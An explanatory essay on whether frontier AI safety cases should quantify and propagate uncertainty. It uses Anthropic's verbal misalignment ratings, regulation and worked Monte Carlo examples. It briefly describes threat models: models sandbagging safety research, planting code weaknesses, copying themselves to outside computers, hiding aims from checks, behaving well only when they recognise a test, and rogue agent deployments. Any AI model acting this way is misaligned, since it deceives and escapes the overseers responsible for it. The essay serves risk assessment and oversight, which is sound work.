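# Should AI safety cases have to quantify and propagate uncertainty?

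## What would the requirement ask a developer to do?

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a new model, they assess whether it could contribute to severe harm, for instance by helping someone plan a biological or cyber attack or by acting outside human control, and they publish some of their findings. These assessments usually end in a verbal label or a single best estimate. The requirement would also make developers state how uncertain each input and modelling assumption is, and carry that uncertainty through to the conclusion.

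Suppose three developers have each assessed the chance that a new model helps someone carry out a deadly attack within a year. The first writes that the risk "is very low". The second writes that it is 1 in a million. The third also gives 1 in a million as its best estimate, but adds that it is 90% confident the figure is between 1 in 50 million and 1 in 5,000, and that all of this assumes nobody steals the model and no attack route matters beyond the four it studied. All three may believe the same things, but a board or regulator can use their statements very differently. In the UK nuclear industry, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Nobody can compare "very low" with thresholds like these. The second developer's estimate is exactly at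 the lower threshold. The third developer's range extends from well below the lower threshold to above the upper one, which is a reason to learn more before release, or at least to ask how well the company guards the model.

### Safety cases and risk assessments

Such a requirement could apply to either of two kinds of document. One is the safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 and that other safety-critical industries later adopted them.

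Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough". Under their sample objective, a risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event killing 1,000 or more people reaches 1 in 10 million a year. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims, for example that the model lacks each of the capabilities an attacker would need. Evidence, such as test results, supports these claims, and the scope sets out the conditions under which the safety case holds. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe at the start. The conclusion must also be about outcomes, so a developer who shows that it ran the best available tests still has to explain why the results show that the system is safe.

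A risk assessment can result in any estimate of risk, whereas the writer of a safety case has a particular conclusion to defend. The primary goal of a risk assessment, according to the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of AI safety research priorities, is "to understand the severity and likelihood of a potential harm". In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk by multiplying how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the sequence is completed, and the size of the harm if it is.

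Risk assessments and safety cases still belong together. A developer can use its risk estimates as evidence in a safety case, and Feakins and colleagues argue that a case without systematic risk management beneath it becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. Uncertainty therefore appears in both, as a spread around a number in the risk assessment and as doubt about a claim in the safety case. If a rule covered only the risk assessment, a developer could compute a wide distribution and then write in its safety case, without qualification, that the risk is below the threshold.

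### What there is to be uncertain about

Suppose a developer wants to know the chance that a criminal group using its model succeeds in a ransomware attack on a company. Murray and colleagues model similar attacks by splitting the chance of success into steps. A simplified version has two steps, in which the group gets into the company's network with deceptive emails (phishing) and then runs malicious code there. If the developer gives the first step a 20% chance of success and the second 50%, the overall chance is 10%. Each of these invented figures is a point estimate, meaning a single number for an uncertain quantity with no statement of how far off it may be.

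The 20% could easily be wrong. The model might write such convincing emails that the true rate is 50%, or spam filters might hold it to 5%. This is parameter uncertainty, in which the developer takes the form of the calculation as given but does not know the true value of an input. *Economic analyses to support decisions about HPV vaccination* (Jit, Levin and colleagues, 2013), a guide for health economists, attributes this uncertainty to data that give only limited information about the value. A developer could narrow it with better data, for example from an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without.

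Now suppose the group could also get in through an unpatched server, and nobody included that route in the calculation. This is structural uncertainty, which means not knowing whether the risk model itself is right. It covers missing pathways, wrong relationships and false premises. Studying phishing more carefully would not add the server to the result. Murray and colleagues use a type of network that normally includes a "leak" term for causes left out of the model. They set this term to zero for simplicity, but they do not claim to have included every path to a successful attack.

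Uncertainty propagation means carrying the uncertainty in the inputs through the model to get a distribution for the result. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a best guess at each input, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. They fit a probability distribution to each set of answers. A computer then draws a value for each input from its distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this many times, a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation. In the ransomware example, a developer might be 90% confident that phishing succeeds between 5% and 50% of the time, and equally confident that the code runs between 20% and 80% of the time. If the two are unrelated, the overall chance comes out at roughly 2% to 28%.

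Risk analysts also distinguish chance variation (aleatory uncertainty) from lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) illustrates the difference with a coin. Experiments can reduce doubt about whether the coin is fair, but they can't remove the uncertainty in a single toss. Murray and colleagues propagate ranges that express only epistemic uncertainty, and they warn that their totals are therefore probably too low where a few rare attacks cause most of the damage.

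Jit and colleagues list one more source of uncertainty, the analyst's choice of method. They would rather have each country fix these choices in advance, in a "reference case" that every analyst follows, than have analysts represent them with a distribution. In frontier AI, an obvious candidate for this treatment is the baseline for marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to that baseline. Many developers report marginal risk, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that they use different baselines, including human performance, the company's previous model and competitors' models. Two developers with identical evidence could publish quite different distributions just because they chose different baselines.

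### The ladder of obligations

A rule could stop at any of five levels. The table applies each to the ransomware example.

| Obligation | What the developer would write | What it could still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal label | "The chance of success is low." | How low, and what result would prove the label wrong |
| Point estimate | "10%." | How far off the figure may be |
| Range | "10%, plausibly 5% to 20%." | How the range follows from the inputs |
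| Propagated parameter uncertainty | "Phishing 5% to 50%, running the code 20% to 80%, together about 2% to 28%." | Attack routes and relationships missing from the model |
| Propagated parameter and structural uncertainty | "About 10% if phishing is the only way in, about 18% if the server offers an equally promising one, each with its own range." | Whatever nobody thought of |

Existing practice allows developers to rate risk in words alone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that risk management standards recognise qualitative, semi-quantitative and quantitative measures of risk, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts all three, including a one-word score such as "moderate". Murray and colleagues describe an intermediate option, a scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues that sorts likelihood into defined bands of odds, so that each word or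 level has at least a rough numerical meaning.

The range in the table is deliberately narrower than the propagated one, because someone who judges the overall spread directly can overlook how much doubt the separate steps contain. A common compromise is deterministic sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes one or a few inputs by hand and sees how the result changes. Jit and colleagues found that many cost-effectiveness studies did only this, varying one input at a time. They grant that this can give insight but object that it does not convey the total uncertainty from all the inputs together. Only a few modellers of HPV vaccination had propagated uncertainty in full, even in rich countries and even though NICE, the body that decides which treatments the health service in England should fund, asks for it. Jit and colleagues suggest two reasons: the models contain many inputs whose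 distributions are hard to determine, and those inputs depend on one another. Both problems would also arise in AI. Propagation also takes a lot of work when the inputs come from people. Murray and colleagues estimate that a single risk model requires up to a month of part-time work from experts who know both AI and the field under attack.

The usual tool for the top rung is scenario analysis, in which the developer repeats the whole analysis under different structural assumptions and reports each result separately, as the table does with the server. Jit and colleagues recommend basing the scenarios on expert opinion where data are missing, and think experts can sometimes assign probabilities to the competing assumptions too. A developer could then merge the scenarios into one distribution, but this would hide which assumption drove the result.

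### The dispute

Those who want an obligation high on the ladder argue that unstated uncertainty misleads the people who have to decide. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put one misalignment risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), but readers can't tell from those words whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold. A label can also hide how little evidence supports it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the outside evaluator METR traces another "very low" primarily to a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, used because the company's models had outgrown most of the relevant tests. Numerical predictions are easier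 to check. Murray and colleagues point out that if a developer predicts a tenfold rise in damages and none appears, it has to review its model, whereas a prediction that damages will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. Yet a single number taken from testing tends to understate the risk, because the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model can do, as the *Singapore Consensus 2026* observes. *Dark Speculation* (2025) expects the task of quantifying risk to fall "inevitably" on firms, regulators or both. On this view, a board that approves a release at "very low" has already acted on some rough figure, and an obligation would let others see and contest that figure and its weak points.

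The opposing view is that a number without data behind it can do more harm than a word, because it looks like a measurement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that quantitative scores, if misused, compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. For some harms, such as loss of control over an AI system, there is no relevant history to count. *Dark Speculation* insists that someone must quantify, but concedes that probabilistic reasoning "loses much of its meaning" when nobody can list the possible events. Even a careful distribution over four known attack routes would leave out any routes that nobody has identified. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to run into difficulty with frontier AI, and they find that the vast majority of analyses in the AI safety case literature are qualitative. High confidence in a safety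 case's main claim also requires extremely high confidence in every claim beneath it. If the main claim depends on ten independent claims, each held with 99% confidence, the confidence that all ten are true is only about 90%. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics in other industries already accuse safety cases of giving false assurance. A simulation might only make a weak case harder to question. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, report "very significant difficulties" in obtaining credible figures for confidence, but recommend the exercise anyway because it produces better safety cases. That is a reason for developers to attempt the numbers, but a much weaker reason for regulators to rely on them.

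## What do AI developers report now, and what do the rules demand?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has rated the risk of misalignment often enough for readers to follow its wording over time. A misaligned model acts on aims its developer did not intend, for instance by skewing the results of safety research it is helping with. Bowman and colleagues wrote the pilot report of October 2025 as practice for duties that the company's own policy might later impose. In February 2026, Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 and its *Risk Report* (2026), which also covers chemical and biological weapons and automated research. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, in April. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2.

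| Date | Models | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | "Low" |

Anthropic attaches no probability to any of these ratings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*) doubts that "very low", "low" or "medium" has a strict definition and calls the August conclusion "kind of vibey". Anthropic comes closest to giving a number in a footnote to the February and April documents, where it explains that it prioritizes threats that could cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example a proportional increase of 50% or more (from 2% to 3%, say). But this figure describes how bad a successful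 act of sabotage would be, not how likely the sabotage is.

### What changed between the ratings

The ratings are harder to compare than the table suggests, because the threat they rate also changed. In February the threat included models that make "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations, but by April Anthropic had excluded honest mistakes. It considered eight pathways to harm in February, six in April, when few outside customers had access to Mythos Preview, and eight again in August. In both February and April, Anthropic gave the example of a future in which models do significant technical work with very little human oversight. It called serious harm in that future "highly plausible" in February, but in April it wrote only that the likelihood "would be higher".

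The April rating also shows that the risk can rise without a change of label. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview riskier than its predecessors but still called the risk "very low". On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card (the document that accompanies a new model) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because alignment risk was "low" in the summary but "very low" in the body. If the ratings had been numbers, such as 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, the mismatch would probably have been easier to notice.

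A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. Three weeks after that, Anthropic raised its rating to "low" for Mythos 5 and Model 2. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of the same model, so a new model can't fully explain the change. In a later system card, Anthropic attributed it to "our increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

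So the single word "low" now covers both Anthropic's estimate of the risk and its uncertainty about that estimate. The company's best estimate may have risen, or it may have stayed the same while the range around it widened. Raising the rating would be reasonable in either case, because expected harm is an average over all possible outcomes, and a longer upper tail raises that average even if the middle of the distribution doesn't move. With a propagated distribution, Anthropic could have reported the two changes separately, and readers could have seen whether better evidence would be likely to bring the rating back down.

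Anthropic leaves out some of the uncertainty it does express when it summarises its risk ratings. In February it rated four threats. It described the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", and the other three as "very low", two of them with the addition "but not negligible". Just below the table of ratings, it summarised all four as "low" and concluded that its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test". The result of such a test depends on how large the risks are. For a catastrophe that would kill a million people, a probability of 0.01% means 100 expected deaths and 1% means 10,000. Someone could reasonably call either probability "low", but the benefits needed to outweigh the risk would differ a hundredfold.

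### How Anthropic reached "low" in August

The August report is the most formal of the series. Anthropic defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that its mitigations fail to prevent, and then divides it three times:

- Total risk = covered pathways + uncovered pathways + deliberate engineering
- Covered pathways = known misalignment + unknown pervasive misalignment + unknown context-dependent misalignment
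- Each type of misalignment = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of that harm left unmitigated

The covered pathways are the eight that Anthropic studied. They include a model holding back effort on safety research, planting weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, and copying itself to outside computers. Uncovered pathways are any others by which misalignment could arise naturally and do harm. Deliberate engineering means a person or an AI system made the model misaligned on purpose. Misalignment is pervasive if it appears in a broad range of situations, and context-dependent if only particular circumstances trigger it.

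These equations are close to the quantitative risk models that Murray and colleagues build, and an analyst could run a Monte Carlo simulation on them. Anthropic fills them with words instead:

| Misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Fraction unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because examples exist | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
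| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, rated jointly with harm | Low, rated jointly with probability | Low |

Readers have to turn these entries into numbers before multiplying them, and multiplication can compound their differences in interpretation. For pervasive misalignment, one reader might take "very low" to mean 0.1% and "somewhat low" to mean 10%, which makes the chance of unmitigated misalignment 0.01%. Another might choose 2% and 40%, and get 0.8%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 20 on the first term and 4 on the second, so their products differ by a factor of 80. Neither could calculate the expected harm, because the harm term is blank.

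Anthropic's rating for one part of the risk also seems inconsistent with what it says about the total. It rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment "low". As Mowshowitz points out, the overall rating then can't be below "low", because a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Yet Anthropic said that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low" and that it chose "low" because of its greater uncertainty. The company may have been thinking only of the covered pathways, or its "low" for engineered misalignment may have been near the bottom of that band. If Anthropic had used numbers, anyone adding them would have seen the inconsistency.

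#### The shared premise

Anthropic supports its ratings with eight main claims. Several of them depend on the first, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks the company relies on. Much of the later argument is that Anthropic would have noticed a certain kind of misalignment and hasn't. For instance, the company rates unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" on four grounds, including its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment of the current ones. A model that could hide its aims from every check would weaken at least these two grounds together, so the four support the rating less strongly than independent grounds would.

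The first limitation Anthropic lists is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and it acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if they did. The verbal ratings can't show how much this matters. Suppose the risk is 1 in 10,000 if models lack covert capabilities and 1 in 20 if they have them, and there is a 2% chance that they have them. The overall risk is then about 1 in 900, eleven times the figure that assumes they lack them, and roughly nine-tenths of it comes from the 2% chance that they don't. These numbers are invented, but from any numbers with a similar pattern, Anthropic's board could see that more evidence about covert capabilities was worth more than further work on the other claims.

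#### The missing pathways

The term for uncovered pathways deals with structural uncertainty. Anthropic deserves some credit for including it, since Murray and colleagues set the corresponding term in their models to zero. Anthropic rates this risk low, claiming that its "threat modeling is sufficient", largely because it searched carefully for other pathways. Mowshowitz objects that the eight pathways are a poor guide to unforeseen ones, because Anthropic has thought specifically about how to handle those eight. The logic seems right to me, but the objection doesn't provide a better figure, and a developer required to give a probability here would be guessing.

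Anthropic explains why it gives no figure for the risk from automated research. In August it wrote, "We do not have consensus on a specific likelihood" (quoted by Mowshowitz). A label hides that disagreement, as a point estimate would. A range showing how much the estimates of Anthropic's staff differ would be more informative than either.

### What outside reviewers could check

METR has reviewed several of these documents, and its verdicts vary. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the company's assessment of sabotage risk. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence on Opus 4.6 "generally clearly represented", although more analysis would have improved the report in places. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was much more critical of the February claim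 that the risk from automated research was very low: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion".

That criticism concerns the argument, so the risk itself could still be very low. It also had some effect, since METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version of the report along the lines anticipated in its updated review. Reviewers can therefore test without numbers, at least roughly, whether evidence supports a verbal claim, but it is harder for them to say how far the evidence falls short. If Anthropic had claimed a risk below 1 in 10,000, METR could have answered that the evidence supported only 1 in 500, and the two could have looked for the input they disagreed on.

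Limited access also restricts what a reviewer can contribute. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August decomposition for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. A reviewer who sees only the report can check its reasoning but can't re-estimate inputs from the underlying data. Requiring developers to publish distributions would not solve that problem unless reviewers could also see where the distributions came from.

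METR has also tried assessing several companies together. In a pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. A single assessor can at least use terms consistently across companies, whereas nobody knows whether one firm's "low" is another's "very low" when each company rates itself.

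### What the developers' own policies ask for

On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) says its Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". However, the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) doesn't commit the company to giving a probability or a range. It commits the company to describing its evidence and mitigations, analysing the risk that remains after mitigation, and explaining whether the benefits justify that risk. External reviewers must comment on whether the information is adequate and the analysis is rigorous, but they don't have to give their own estimate of the risk.

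Anthropic is more willing to use numbers for capabilities. One of its thresholds for automated AI research is a doubling of the rate of progress, and another is whether models could replace its research staff at no more than five times the cost. An earlier policy also included a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin meant to ensure that evaluations would detect danger before a model became dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer. Its techniques could not give confident predictions, so it had relied on observation and "rough predictions". Opponents of a numerical obligation can fairly cite this episode, because Anthropic put a precise-looking margin into a policy before anyone could measure it. But having a number also made the shortfall visible, and Anthropic added that quantitative predictions might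 become necessary in future.

OpenAI follows a similar pattern. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) roughly defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It gives no figure for the probability and says only that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI sorts capabilities into levels called "High" and "Critical", and the burden of proof can partly substitute for a probability. Axios reported that in August 2026 the company was slowing the release of a model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. In November, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases.

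Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) also provides for safety cases once a model reaches one of its "critical capability levels". The company then has to show that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It runs early-warning evaluations with alert thresholds below the critical levels, which leaves a margin for error in measuring capability. The framework does not define acceptable risk as a probability, so the safety case's conclusion has no such margin.

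### What the law asks for

The European Union comes closest to demanding an account of uncertainty. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The requirement has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. Providers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply.

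Signatories of the code commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm, though a one-word score is enough. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that accounts for limitations, changes and uncertainties in the sources of risk, the assessment and the mitigations. The code's examples include tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities and safeguards that attackers get around.

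This does oblige developers to consider uncertainty in the inputs and let it affect the decision. However, a margin is the distance between an estimate and a limit, and an official would probably struggle to check that distance when the estimate is "moderate" and the limit is "acceptable". A developer could widen its margin a lot or hardly at all and describe it in the same terms either way.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assess catastrophic risk, and they must summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, but for likelihood it requires only that the risk be "foreseeable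 and material". It does not prescribe a format for estimates or a safety margin. In its labels, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning rather than the statutory one, which it deals with in separate compliance documents.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This gives developers a reason to describe risk in words rather than numbers, because a prosecutor could compare "1 in a million" with a company's internal estimates, while almost any estimate is compatible with "very low". A rule that required numbers would probably need to protect honest estimates that turn out wrong, or developers would give ranges too wide to be useful.

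New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature later amended it to follow California's law closely. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like California's law, leaves developers free to state likelihood in words.

### How readers understand the words

This freedom matters more because people disagree about what the words mean. Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA's office for intelligence estimates, gave an early example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Kent meant a probability of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

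The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, tries to prevent this with a published scale. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked 223 people to read sentences from an IPCC report and give the probability they thought was intended. Their answers were closer to 50% than the scale prescribes, even when they could look up the definitions. Budescu and colleagues found the same tendency in 2014 among more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

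If the same tendency holds for AI risk, the public may take "very low" to mean a higher probability than Anthropic intends, so vague labels don't necessarily make a risk sound smaller. But the experiments mostly concern probabilities far above those that matter here. The lowest category on the IPCC's scale, "exceptionally unlikely", covers 0 to 1%, and a regulator with a threshold of 1 in a million would need much finer divisions.

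The IPCC also rates confidence separately from likelihood, in words that reflect the quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts. If Anthropic had done this in August 2026, it could have left its rating at "very low" and lowered its confidence. Defined bands and a separate confidence rating would take a developer very little work, and neither requires a simulation. But readers still couldn't see how doubt about covert capabilities affects the final rating unless someone carried that doubt through the calculation.

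## How is uncertainty propagated, and what can it change?

A computer can run a Monte Carlo simulation in seconds, but first an analyst has to write down the model, choose a distribution for each input and state which inputs vary together. Nearly all the judgement goes into these steps. A developer that does them badly can follow the whole procedure and still publish a meaningless range.

### Writing the model

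A model of an attack has to show which steps must all succeed and which are alternatives. For steps that must all succeed, Murray and colleagues multiply the probabilities of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. If an attacker can try several routes independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 minus the chance that they all fail.

In the ransomware example, the unpatched server raised the overall chance of success from 10% to 18%. With two ways in at 20% each, the chance of getting in is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%, and the malicious code then runs half the time. An analyst who treated the routes as two separate attacks, each with a 10% chance of success, would get 19% by wrongly assuming that the group had two independent chances to run its code.

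The analyst must also decide how finely to divide the attack. Small steps are easier for experts to estimate and easier to match with a test of the AI model's abilities. But Murray and colleagues warn that a fine division leaves out routes that an expert judging the whole attack would implicitly allow for. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for the same step, so the product of their estimates may not correspond to any attack that someone could carry out.

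### Choosing the distributions

Uncertainty is hard to propagate when each input has only a range. In its guidance on nuclear risk assessment, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks for a probability distribution for each input, which analysts can derive from data or, for rare events, from expert judgement. The NRC expects inputs to be more uncertain for new reactor designs because they have no operating history. A newly trained AI model similarly has little or no operating history.

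The shape of the distribution has to suit the quantity. Faes (2025), in *Avoiding Two Common Pitfalls in Uncertainty Propagation*, complains that many engineers default to the normal distribution, or bell curve, even for quantities that can't be negative. Suppose an expert thinks a probability is about 1% but might be as high as 10%. A bell curve centred on 1%, with a 5% chance of exceeding 10%, would put 43% of the draws below zero. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, avoids negative values and suits inputs that might be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. It can still produce values above 1, so for probabilities Murray and colleagues use beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1. For quantities without natural limits, such as the size of a ransom, they fit a related distribution, PERT, using a minimum, a most likely value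 and a maximum.

Sometimes an analyst knows only the limits of a quantity, not which values between them are likelier. Faes shows that sampling as if all the values were equally likely can badly underestimate the worst case. For example, if three probabilities each lie between 0.001 and 0.1, their product could be as high as 1 in 1,000, but only about one sample in 5,000 would come within 10% of that figure. An analyst who wants the worst case should therefore calculate it directly.

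A simulation can also start from ranges that have little to do with the evidence. *CORTEX* (2025), a framework for scoring the risks of AI systems in use, runs 10,000 draws for each vulnerability. In its example, likelihood and impact vary by 10% either side of the analyst's figures, so their product can never be more than 21% above its starting value, however little the analyst knew. A developer could meet a loosely worded obligation this way and convey more confidence than if they had simply rated the risk "low".

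### What a clean test record supports

Many of a developer's inputs will come from tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose an AI agent attempts 1,000 tasks and never tries to get around its restrictions. The observed failure rate is zero, but nobody should put zero into the model. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

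- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 trials, the bound is 0.3%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule for samples larger than 30 to surgeons reporting operations without complications. An analyst who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would enter the result in a simulation as a beta distribution with a mean of about 0.1% and a 95th percentile of about 0.3%.

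A clean record therefore supports a much weaker claim than it might seem to. If the agent handles a million tasks a day, a failure rate of 0.3% means 3,000 failures a day. The developer would need about three million trials without a failure to support a bound of 1 in a million on the failure rate.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If the 1,000 tasks are 50 scenarios, each reworded 20 times, the effective number of trials may be close to 50 and the bound close to 6%. If a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is in a test, even three million clean trials would provide little evidence about how it behaves elsewhere.

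### An invented example with three factors

Consider an example with invented numbers. A catastrophe requires three things to happen within a year: a capable group tries to misuse the model, the safeguards fail, and the attack succeeds. The developer's median estimate for each probability is 0.01, so it thinks the true value is equally likely to be above or below 0.01. It is 90% confident that each probability is between 0.001 and 0.1. The regulator's threshold for the overall risk is 1 in 100,000.

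A lognormal distribution fits these estimates if its logarithm has a standard deviation of σ = ln(10)/1.645 ≈ 1.40, since the 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. The product of independent lognormal quantities is also lognormal, so formulas give the results that a simulation would approximate:

- Median = 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in a million
- Standard deviation of the logarithm: s = σ√3 ≈ 2.42
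- Mean = median × exp(s²/2) ≈ 1.9 in 100,000
- 95th percentile = median × exp(1.645s) ≈ 5.4 in 100,000
- Chance of exceeding the threshold = 1 − Φ(ln(10)/s) ≈ 17%

Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The last line contains ln(10) because the threshold is ten times the median.

If the developer multiplied its three best guesses, it would report a risk of 1 in a million, well below the threshold. But the mean is 19 times higher, almost twice the threshold, because a high draw raises the average far more than a low draw reduces it. One draw might give 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.06, or 3 in 100,000, which is 30 times the median. A low draw can be at most 1 in a million below the median, since risk can't be negative.

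So the developer could truthfully say both that the risk is probably below the threshold, since 83% of the distribution is, and that the expected risk is above it. A rule would have to state which figure determines whether the developer meets the threshold. The NRC generally compares the mean with its limits, because it intends the limits to apply to means. It notes that in typical nuclear assessments the mean falls between the 70th and 80th percentiles of the distribution. In this example the mean falls at about the 89th, because the inputs are so uncertain.

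The precision of the results also depends on the number of draws. The standard error of a simulated mean is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of draws. Here the standard deviation is about 19 times the mean, so even after 10,000 draws the standard error would be 19% of the mean. With the same number of draws, the estimated chance of exceeding the threshold would be accurate to within about half a percentage point. The NRC advises analysts to keep increasing the number of draws until the standard error stabilizes or reaches a small value chosen beforehand. It also recommends Latin hypercube sampling, which covers each distribution more evenly and needs far fewer draws.

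### When the inputs move together

The 17% depends on the three inputs being independent, which they probably wouldn't be. If the model is more capable than the developer's tests suggest, more groups may try to misuse it, it may be better at helping them defeat its safeguards, and attacks may succeed more often. In the extreme case, a single unknown quantity determines all three inputs, so whenever one is at its 95th percentile, the others are too. The standard deviation of the logarithm is then 3σ, or about 4.20, instead of σ√3.

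| | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Fully dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 95th percentile | 5.4 in 100,000 | 28 in 100,000 | 100 in 100,000 |
| Chance of exceeding 1 in 100,000 | 17% | 25% | 29% |

(The correlation is between the logarithms of the inputs.)

The median stays the same in all three columns, but the 95th percentile rises almost twentyfold. Someone who looked only at the best estimate would not notice the dependence.

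The mean rises even more and becomes hard to estimate. With full dependence, the lognormal formula gives a mean of 6.8 in 1,000, but about four-fifths of that comes from impossible draws in which the "probabilities" are above 1. If the analyst caps each input at 1, the mean drops to 1.7 in 1,000. With independent inputs, the same cap barely changes the mean. When inputs are both very uncertain and strongly dependent, the mean depends on the far tails of the distributions, where nobody has data, so a reviewer should ask how the developer chose the shape of the tail.

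Inputs can be dependent even when the things they describe have no physical connection. The NRC gives the example of two valves in a nuclear plant that both have to fail before the system does. Engineers estimate both failure rates from the same records, so if those records understate the rate for one valve, they understate it for the other. The NRC calls this the state-of-knowledge correlation. If X is the uncertain failure probability, the chance that both valves fail is X², and

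- E(X²) = [E(X)]² + Var(X)

so an analyst who just squares the average leaves out the variance. With the NRC's figures, the mean is then too low by a factor of 2.7 and the variance of the result by a factor of about 50. Analysts can avoid this by drawing one value in each round of the simulation and using it for both valves. The error can also grow unnoticed if they discard combinations of failures that seem too rare to matter, since some would have seemed common enough to keep if the analysts had allowed for the correlation.

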